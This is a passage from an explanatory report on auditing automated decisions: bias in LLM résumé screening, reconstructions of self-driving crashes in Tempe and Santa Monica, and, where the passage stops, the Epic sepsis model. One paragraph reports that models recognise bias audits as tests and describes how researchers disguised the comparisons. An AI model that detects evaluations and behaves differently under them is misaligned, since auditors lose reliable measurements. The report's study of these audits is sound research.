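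Small changes to the task had effects that were hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The description of Meta praised diversity, so Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, but the gap stayed about the same size. A description of the software company Palantir also produced a gap in the same direction.

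Part of the change may have come from stricter selection. The realistic prompts made all four open models accept fewer people:

| Model | Accepted with simple prompt | Accepted with realistic prompt | Accepted with realistic prompt after internal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
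| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

If a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to rejection for a different name to change the decision. An auditor who tests a system with an easier cutoff than the employer uses may therefore miss a bias that affects real applicants.

The last column shows the effect of an attempt to remove the bias from inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on invented paragraphs about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. After scaling, the difference between the two averages gave a direction, *u*, along which the activations varied with race. They then moved the activations for every résumé to the midpoint between the groups:

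v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here *v* is the original activation, ⟨v, u⟩ is its position along the direction *u*, and *b* is the midpoint. If paragraphs about Black people average 3 on this direction and those about White people average 1, the edit sets every résumé to 2. The researchers did the same for sex and applied both edits at every layer of the model.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to under one point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced them when the résumé had no name but listed membership of a college alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The editing direction came from unrelated paragraphs about race, so its success suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. Deleting names from résumés may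 therefore not remove all signs of race.

The edit had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points under the realistic prompt. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in acceptance rate mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain this increase, because closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower rate to the higher one would add only six points to the average. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models.

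Examining a model's internal representations can also help an auditor. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which used some of the same résumés, found that behavioural tests often understate how much these representations distinguish between groups. Such a distinction may not have affected a particular decision, but the auditor can test whether it did.

### Results from newer models

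Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of the later models also favoured women.

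Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reran the Karvonen and Marks résumés on seven models and found gaps of about three to five points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. They counted a gap only if race or gender rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons.

Other studies found little or no evidence of racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with caste.

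These findings are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found very small gaps with simple prompts. The evidence suggests that a name has a small average effect in simple tests of recent models. To learn how one employer's system treats applicants, an auditor needs that employer's full prompt, including the company description and the instructions on how many people to accept.

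Both studies that found little bias also found that the order of the candidates mattered. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about as large as any demographic effect they measured. If a system compares applicants, the decision record therefore needs to include the other résumés and their order.

Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications under different names, every model ranked them as equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models described the request as a test in only 2 per cent of their open-ended answers. Auditors can avoid the most obvious clue, near-identical applications side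 by side, by submitting each version in a separate session.

Auditors can also test the wrong characteristic. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The post-trained versions were 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, whose graduation dates signalled their age. An auditor who changed only names would have missed this. Post-training also made the models' decisions agree more often, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent.

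### Why one rerun proves little

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero and treated each answer as fixed. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs, even with settings that were supposed to make the models' answers repeatable.

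Suppose a model rejects a candidate 70 per cent of the time whatever her name is. If an auditor runs her résumé once under each of two names, the two answers will differ 42 per cent of the time, although the name has no effect. The auditor has to run both versions repeatedly and compare the rejection rates.

For example, the model might reject the candidate in 14 of 20 runs under her own name and in 9 of 20 under another. The rates are 70 and 45 per cent, a gap of 25 points. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

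(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates and *n* is the number of runs under each name. The interval runs from about −5 to 55 points, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. With the same rates over 200 runs each, it narrows to about 16 to 34 points. To estimate this gap to within ten points either way, the auditor would need about 176 runs per name.

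Bone and colleagues ran each version of a comparison only 20 times, with the candidate of interest listed first in half of the runs. That was enough for their purpose because they averaged across 760 different comparisons for each model. An auditor examining one rejection has no other candidates to average across.

Even a precisely measured difference in rejection rates does not show that the name caused the original rejection. If the model rejects the candidate in 70 of every 100 runs under her own name and in 45 under the other, at least 25 of the 70 rejections depend on the name. At most 55 do, because the model accepts her in only 55 runs under the other name. So the chance that the name caused her rejection is between 36 and 79 per cent. The auditor can conclude that the name put her at a disadvantage, but not that she would have got the interview under the other name.

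Running the model more times also cannot separate the effect of a name from the model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the answers changed in 14.1 per cent of cases. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers recommend comparing every edit of interest with a harmless edit of similar length.

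This comparison can also strengthen a finding of bias. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examined models that grade call-centre staff. Changing identity details altered 5.41 per cent of the judgements by Claude Sonnet 4, against a baseline of 1.33 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88 and 9.00 per cent, so most of its apparent bias could have been instability.

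An auditor of a single rejection should try several names for each demographic group, along with irrelevant edits such as a different job title for a referee. If the irrelevant edits reverse the decision as often as the names do, the auditor has no good evidence of discrimination. But the employer is then rejecting people for reasons unrelated to their qualifications, which is a separate problem.

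### Two queries per decision

Barach's hiring audit, published in August 2026, re-scores each candidate with the advantaged group's protected attributes and flags the decision if the outcome changes. It needs only two queries per decision because the models it tests always give the same application the same score. Barach calls a decision "harmed" if the system rejected the real application but would have accepted the altered one.

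Barach trained two models for the test, one on census records and one on records of criminal defendants. Neither dataset contains hiring decisions. In the census data, the qualifications were education, working hours and type of employer. One candidate scored 28.1 and was rejected, but she scored 66.3 with her protected attributes replaced. The explanation listed −9.83 points for being a woman, −7.16 for age and −4.52 for race.

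Those three figures add up to −21.5 points, but the score changed by 38. They come from a simpler linear model fitted to the scores, which did not reproduce the real model's behaviour for this candidate. The two queries are reliable evidence that the protected attributes together changed the decision, but the list does not reliably show how much each one contributed.

The method flagged 8.0 per cent of the 14,653 census decisions in the test, but only 0.90 per cent, or about 130 people, were harmed. The other people flagged passed as themselves but failed when given the advantaged group's attributes. This is strange because those attributes should rarely lower a score. Age may be one cause, since Barach treats people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, although older workers often earn more.

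Barach also measured how quickly reviewers could find the harmed candidates. When reviewers read the files with the largest score changes first, they found half of the harmed candidates after reading 1 per cent of the files, compared with 32 per cent when they chose files by group membership. Finding 80 per cent of the harmed candidates required reading 34 per cent of the files, even in order of score change. The exercise is somewhat artificial, because the two queries have already identified every rejection that the altered attributes would reverse, and a reviewer could read just those 130 or so files.

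Reversing all the flagged decisions raised the ratio of women's pass rate to men's from 7.8 to 44.9 per cent. Much of the remaining gap came from differences between men and women in qualifications such as working hours, which the test had left unchanged.

### Counterfactual fairness

Whether an auditor should leave working hours unchanged depends on the question. Kusner and colleagues proposed a broader standard in 2017, called counterfactual fairness. It asks whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, with all the consequences that would have had for their life. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) states the condition as

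P(Ŷₐ = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

*A* is the protected attribute, *a* is the person's actual value and *a*′ is another value. *Z* is everything else the auditor observes about the person. Ŷₐ is the decision with the attribute set to *a*, and *o* is a possible outcome, such as rejection. The two probabilities must be equal for every outcome.

To calculate the right-hand side, the auditor needs a causal model, which describes how the attribute affects the rest of a person's record. Take a screening rule that requires seven years' experience, and a woman who has six. Assume that women in her field lose two years to career breaks on average, so a woman's experience equals *u* − 2 and a man's equals *u*, where *u* stands for everything else that affects it. The calculation has three steps:

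1. Abduction: work out the unobserved factors from the person's actual record. She has six years, so *u* is 8.
2. Action: change her sex to male in the causal model and keep *u* at 8.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on sex, then apply the rule. Her experience becomes eight years, and she passes.

The rule is therefore unfair to her by this standard. A test that changed only her name would show no discrimination, because she would still have six years' experience and the rule would reject her both times.

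The result depends on the causal model. If career breaks reduce women's experience by half a year, the counterfactual man would have 6.5 years' experience and the rule would reject him too. An employer and a rejected applicant could each defend a different figure, and the auditor usually lacks the data on the applicant's life needed to choose between them. This is why Barach, who cites Kusner and colleagues, tests only how the scoring model uses the attributes it receives.

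### Can an auditor change only someone's race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea behind such tests. They argue that an auditor cannot change a person's race or sex while keeping the rest of the person the same. Being a woman in a particular society partly consists of things such as how others expect her to behave and what work they offer her. If an auditor removes all of these, it is unclear how the attribute that remains is still sex. If the auditor keeps them, the comparison is no longer between two people who differ only in sex.

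The choice of colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment illustrates the difficulty. Attending Howard University is a qualification, but the university is also part of the history of Black education in the United States. An auditor who changes only the name treats the college as unrelated to race, while one who also changes the college treats it as part of race. An auditor cannot determine from the data which comparison is right.

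A defender of paired tests can reply that changing a name on a résumé does not require changing anyone's race. The test measures the name's effect on the screener, and that effect exists whichever account of race is correct. An employer who rejects an applicant under one name and accepts the same résumé under another has treated her differently because of the name.

This reply is convincing for a narrow claim about names, but a name can signal more than race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their names also suggest social class. Yang and colleagues make the same point in causal terms, calling every edit a "compound treatment" because it changes the wording along with the attribute. The pain-management study used two names per group to separate the effect of an individual name from that of the group, but this does not help if both names for a group suggest the same class.

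### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit, but the audit does not have to include paired tests. It must be independent, and employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, as N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144*. Data & Society notes in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that applicants may request an alternative method of assessment. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties starting at $500.

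The audit reports each group's impact ratio, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. Under a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not set a minimum.

An impact ratio near 1 can hide many individual cases in which the decision changed with the name. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini accepted about 78 per cent of applicants under both White and Black names, which gives a ratio of almost exactly 1. Yet it gave different answers to the two names in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 871 of them and only the Black applicant in 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out. The researchers ran each application only once, so some of these differences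 may be random variation. An auditor would have to rerun the individual cases to find out.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91 per cent of applicants, so its gap of 2.12 percentage points gives a ratio of about 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, where few applicants received callbacks, a gap of about 3 points gives a ratio of 0.67. A low ratio, like the simple comparisons in Rotterdam, doesn't by itself prove that the tool responded to sex or race.

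In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review criticised how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, handled complaints and checked whether companies complied. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

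The agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor published an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Without that disclosure, applicants often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to ask for their résumé to be tested again.

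## Self-driving car collisions: replaying the scene and testing variations

Investigators cannot repeat a car crash the way an auditor can submit one résumé to a screening model 200 times, so they rebuild the scene from the vehicle's records, then run driving software through it in simulation and change one thing at a time. The best-documented early example followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The crash was investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

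The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a crash from a nearly complete decision record, including the exact software version. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. It was driving itself along a mapped route while an employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. it hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45-mph limit, away from any crosswalk.

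### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car detected her with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. It logged these steps:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
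| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; braking held back |
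| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as something that had just appeared, even though she was walking across the road the whole time. It also treated any object in the class "other" as stationary.

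At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car responded, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator heard no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

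Uber relied on the operator to handle these cases. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman. Over the whole trip, the operator was looking down toward the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

### What the log showed and what investigators inferred

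The log records when the car detected the woman, how it classified her and what path it predicted, but not why the classification kept changing. At one point the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it explains that the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing. Telling these two faults apart would require testing the classifier on similar scenes. Because of a communication delay, it is also unclear from the log whether the car had started its gentle slowdown before the operator took over.

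The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her record unusual events, but the tablet's data contradicted her. Investigators concluded that she had been distracted by her phone, although the camera could not capture its screen. They had video of her placing the phone in the console before the trip, the direction of her gaze, and records of a television show streaming to her account throughout the drive. The inference is strong because this evidence came from separate sources.

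When police returned at the same hour with an officer in clothes similar to the woman's, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The video of the road could easily have misled investigators, because the woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if no driver could have reacted in time.

The NTSB therefore inferred that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It counted from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened, and calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It didn't count from when the radar detected the woman because the car was still leaving a curve then, and drivers in a curve rarely look beyond their own lane. The estimate is cautious because the board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop,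 although a braking car covers only half as much ground in that time as one at constant speed. By the board's braking figure, full braking could have started as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight.

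### Rerunning the crash with different software

Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have responded. The simulations covered 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later reran the scene with its September 2018 software. In this simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and predicted that she would cross. It started braking more than four seconds before that moment, and the car did not hit her.

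Uber's result is weaker evidence than it appears because its engineers had revised the software after studying this crash, so the software should at least have succeeded in the same scene. They had also made several changes at once, and the rerun does not show which were needed. The new software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, dropped the one-second delay, and could brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

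A rough calculation from the log helps separate them. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency.

| Change to the braking at 1.2 seconds | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| No delay, and hard braking allowed within the old limits | 30–35 mph |
| The same, but with braking force allowed to build up as fast as in Uber's revised software | 20–25 mph |
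| Immediate braking at the maximum that the car and road allowed | Stops just short of her |

The last row is optimistic, because brakes take a moment to reach full force. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the old software also increased its braking slowly. Under its old limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it had that much room until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time without any change to the braking. The wrong prediction therefore contributed more to the crash than the delay did.

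### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Alphabet's Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), states that the car was travelling at 17 mph with nobody inside. The child got out of a vehicle in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

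Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed and does not assess the comparison with a human driver. The crash report filed with regulators, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph, but that number also comes from Waymo.

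If two drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared from 17 mph, the one who starts braking about a quarter of a second later will hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6. A small error in the assumed human reaction time would therefore change the result considerably. Waymo's post calls the model "peer-reviewed" but does not name it or give its inputs or margin of error.

The model was probably NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict". It came from research Waymo (2022) released on human response times and on comparing its cars with human drivers. NIEON represents a sober person who is already looking at the danger, so it sets a higher standard than an average driver, who is sometimes distracted. But it focuses on when a person would react to a threat (Waymo, 2026), so it does not show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly after seeing a school, a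 line of cars and children getting out.

In June 2026 Waymo announced a newer reference driver, ReD, that can also anticipate risks and choose between braking and swerving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying model, and four of its seven authors work at Waymo. The model treats driving as an effort to avoid surprise. The simulated driver keeps revising its expectations of what other people will do, and chooses a manoeuvre that allows for uncertainty about their intentions. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so if outsiders had the data on the Santa Monica scene, they could test what ReD would have done there.

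The inquiry by NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, focuses mainly on the car's approach to the school. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the case on 28 January, NHTSA asks whether the car used appropriate caution and obeyed speed limits. The car hit the child in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. A car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so investigators need to know how fast the Waymo was going when it left the slower zone.

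The official accounts also differ on whether the SUV was double-parked. NHTSA says it was, while the NTSB, using video from the school and the car, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. This affects any reconstruction because a driver might take double-parked cars beside a school as a clearer warning than a queue that children are getting out.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account on 3 March. In November, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry but gave no outcome.

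### Mapping where the outcome changes

To examine a self-driving car collision, the auditor first rebuilds the scene from the logs: the road, the position and speed of everyone in it, and whatever blocked the car's view. The auditor then runs the original software with nothing changed. If the simulated car does not brake when the real one did, the reconstruction is missing something and further results are unreliable. Once the simulation matches the real event, the auditor changes the car's speed, the moment a pedestrian appears, the visibility or someone's path, and runs the software again. Repeating this over many combinations shows which conditions turn the collision into a safe stop.

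This example uses simple physics instead of Waymo's software. It assumes that a human driver starts braking one second after the child appears and that every driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Waymo's figure of 14 mph then implies that the child appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. The table gives the speed at impact for other drivers if the child appears at that distance.

| Approach speed | Braking starts after 0.74 s | After 1 s | After 1.25 s |
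|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | No collision | 8 mph | 14 mph |
| 13 mph | No collision | No collision | 7 mph |

The company's claim may be correct for a driver approaching at 17 mph, but a more cautious driver approaching at 13 mph could have avoided the child even if they reacted more slowly than Waymo's car. The real distances and reaction times may differ from these, but an investigator could fill in this table from the logs.

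An auditor can learn more from such a map than from a single rerun. If the original event lies close to the boundary, a small measurement error could reverse the conclusion, so the auditor should report the result as uncertain. If every plausible variation ends in a collision, the cause probably lies earlier, for example in the speed the car chose before the child came into view.

### When a replay stops being valid

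The simplest form of replay feeds recorded sensor data into new software and shows what the software would have done. This works until the new software would have moved the car differently. After that, the recorded images no longer match the car's simulated position, so the simulator has to generate new ones.

People's behaviour is harder to simulate than images. A replay normally keeps everyone else on their recorded paths, even when the car's new behaviour would have made them act differently. If the simulated car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind may drive into it, because the driver of that car had no reason to slow down when the recording was made.

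Volvo's reconstruction depends on this kind of assumption, namely that the woman would keep walking in a straight line at constant speed. In the 17 variations without a collision, braking gave her enough time to walk out of the car's path. But the real video shows her looking toward the car about one second before impact. If the car had braked earlier, she might have hurried, turned back or frozen in front of it. Some of those 17 variations might then have ended in low-speed collisions.

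A replay is most reliable when the change comes too late for others to respond. In Santa Monica, braking a quarter of a second earlier would have given the child almost no time to change course. But if the car approached at 10 mph from the corner, she might see it sooner and wait, or the adults nearby might act differently. The longer the simulation runs after the change, the less reliable the recorded paths are as a guide to what would have happened.

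The usual remedy is to replace the recordings with models of how people react. These models can be wrong too, so the auditor should try several, including one in which the pedestrian stops and one in which she runs. If the car avoids her in every case, the auditor does not have to guess how she would have reacted. The same problem arises when an auditor replays software agents that respond to one another.

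### Looking for rare failures

In a scenario test, a child might step out from behind an SUV in daylight. The tester might turn this into a stress test by wetting the road, lowering the sun and shortening the distance to the child until the car fails. A scenario test suits a question about one known event, while a stress test can find dangers that nobody has yet encountered on the road.

Random combinations rarely produce a failure in a well-developed system, so testers search for one. They measure how close each run came to a collision, for instance by the smallest gap between the car and the child. They then change the conditions in whichever direction made the gap smaller, and repeat. This can find a failure in far fewer runs, but testers cannot tell from the number of collisions they find how often collisions would happen in traffic, because all of them may be versions of one extremely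 unlikely event.

To estimate the frequency, the tester needs to know how common the dangerous conditions are. One technique, importance sampling, deliberately includes more difficult cases than real traffic does and then corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not. The conditions in run *i*, xᵢ, have probability p(xᵢ) in real traffic and q(xᵢ) in the test.

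Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle on one trip in 10,000. Simulating 10,000 ordinary trips would produce only about one such event, so the tester includes it in half of the 10,000 runs. The car fails in 50 of those 5,000. The tester weights each failure by the event's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million trips. If pedestrians near schools step out ten times as often, the rate there is ten times as high, so the estimate depends on accurate traffic data.

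### What no failures in 3,000 trials proves

A developer may report that its system passed every test. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 3,000 trials, *p* is about 0.001, so a system that fails more than once in 1,000 trials on average would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. For *n* trials without a failure, *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 successful trials cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would be alarming for a taxi service that makes thousands of trips a day.

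The calculation requires independent trials drawn from the conditions the system will face, so it does not work for hand-picked scenarios. If a developer picks 3,000 daytime scenes with people on crosswalks, a car that always fails when people cross away from crosswalks at night will pass them all. Its failure rate in real traffic could be far above 0.1 per cent. Small variations of one scene are not independent, because a car that handles one will probably handle the rest.

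Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and the company's records showed no earlier case of a car striking a pedestrian. Under the formula, the rate of such collisions would be below one in about 17,000 trips. But Uber kept changing its software, and operators could intervene before a mistake became a crash. The fleet's record therefore applied to many software versions working with human operators, not to the software that was driving that night.

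Data from public roads are more representative than data from chosen scenarios, but it is still difficult to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside human benchmarks. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 43 per cent of its reported collisions involved a change in speed of less than 1 mph. Waymo acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate with high certainty how often human drivers have such minor collisions.

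### Coverage, realism and the choice of tests

The oldest objection to scenario testing is that nobody can list every situation a car will meet. Supporters reply that developers can add each new accident and near miss to the collection and test combinations of them. This assumes that companies act on what they already know. In Tempe, Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and the operators met them routinely, but the driving software did not include such crossings among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. A longer list of scenarios would have helped only if the engineers had required the software to pass the added tests.

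Simulations can also omit the fault that caused the accident. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, whereas Uber's system had failed to identify what its sensors detected. Physical tests partly address this problem. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the Tempe conditions on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably, which supports the simulation's main result, although a dummy cannot show how a frightened person would react.

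The companies whose cars crashed also ran or designed much of the analysis. Uber tested its own correction, and Waymo compared its car with its own model of a human driver. The companies can reply that they have the logs and software the analysis requires, and that publishing methods and code lets others check it. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but not of a single figure like 14 mph published without its inputs. An outside investigator could settle such a claim by choosing the variations after the company has fixed the software version, then publishing every result.

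A software correction may fail in traffic even when the company considers it complete. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the correction was fully in place, The Straits Times reported. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. To judge that record, a regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March and whether anyone would have noticed each violation.

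## A hospital sepsis alert: monitoring a system after it goes live

Regulators could judge Waymo's school-bus correction only by what its cars did in traffic afterwards. Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients will become dangerously ill. The best-studied software of this kind predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals had sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

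Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version added up weighted features of the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. It recalculated the score every 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a cutoff the hospital had chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

### The first version's results

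In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, an account by the federal institute that funded the research. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. The model missed 1,709 of them, although it sent alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

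| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,080 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,820 |

Only 12 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.63, which means that, given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63 per cent of the time. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

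Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An auditor therefore has to record which event a score predicts and what counts as the start of that event.

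### One alert, step by step

Suppose a hospital sends an alert at any score of 6 or more, the cutoff Michigan used. An auditor examines this invented patient's record:

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Nurse records a fever and a fast pulse | 4 |
| 14:10 | Doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation | – |
| 14:20 | Model recalculates | 4 |
| 14:30 | Doctor orders antibiotics | – |
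| 14:40 | Model recalculates and sends an alert | 9 |
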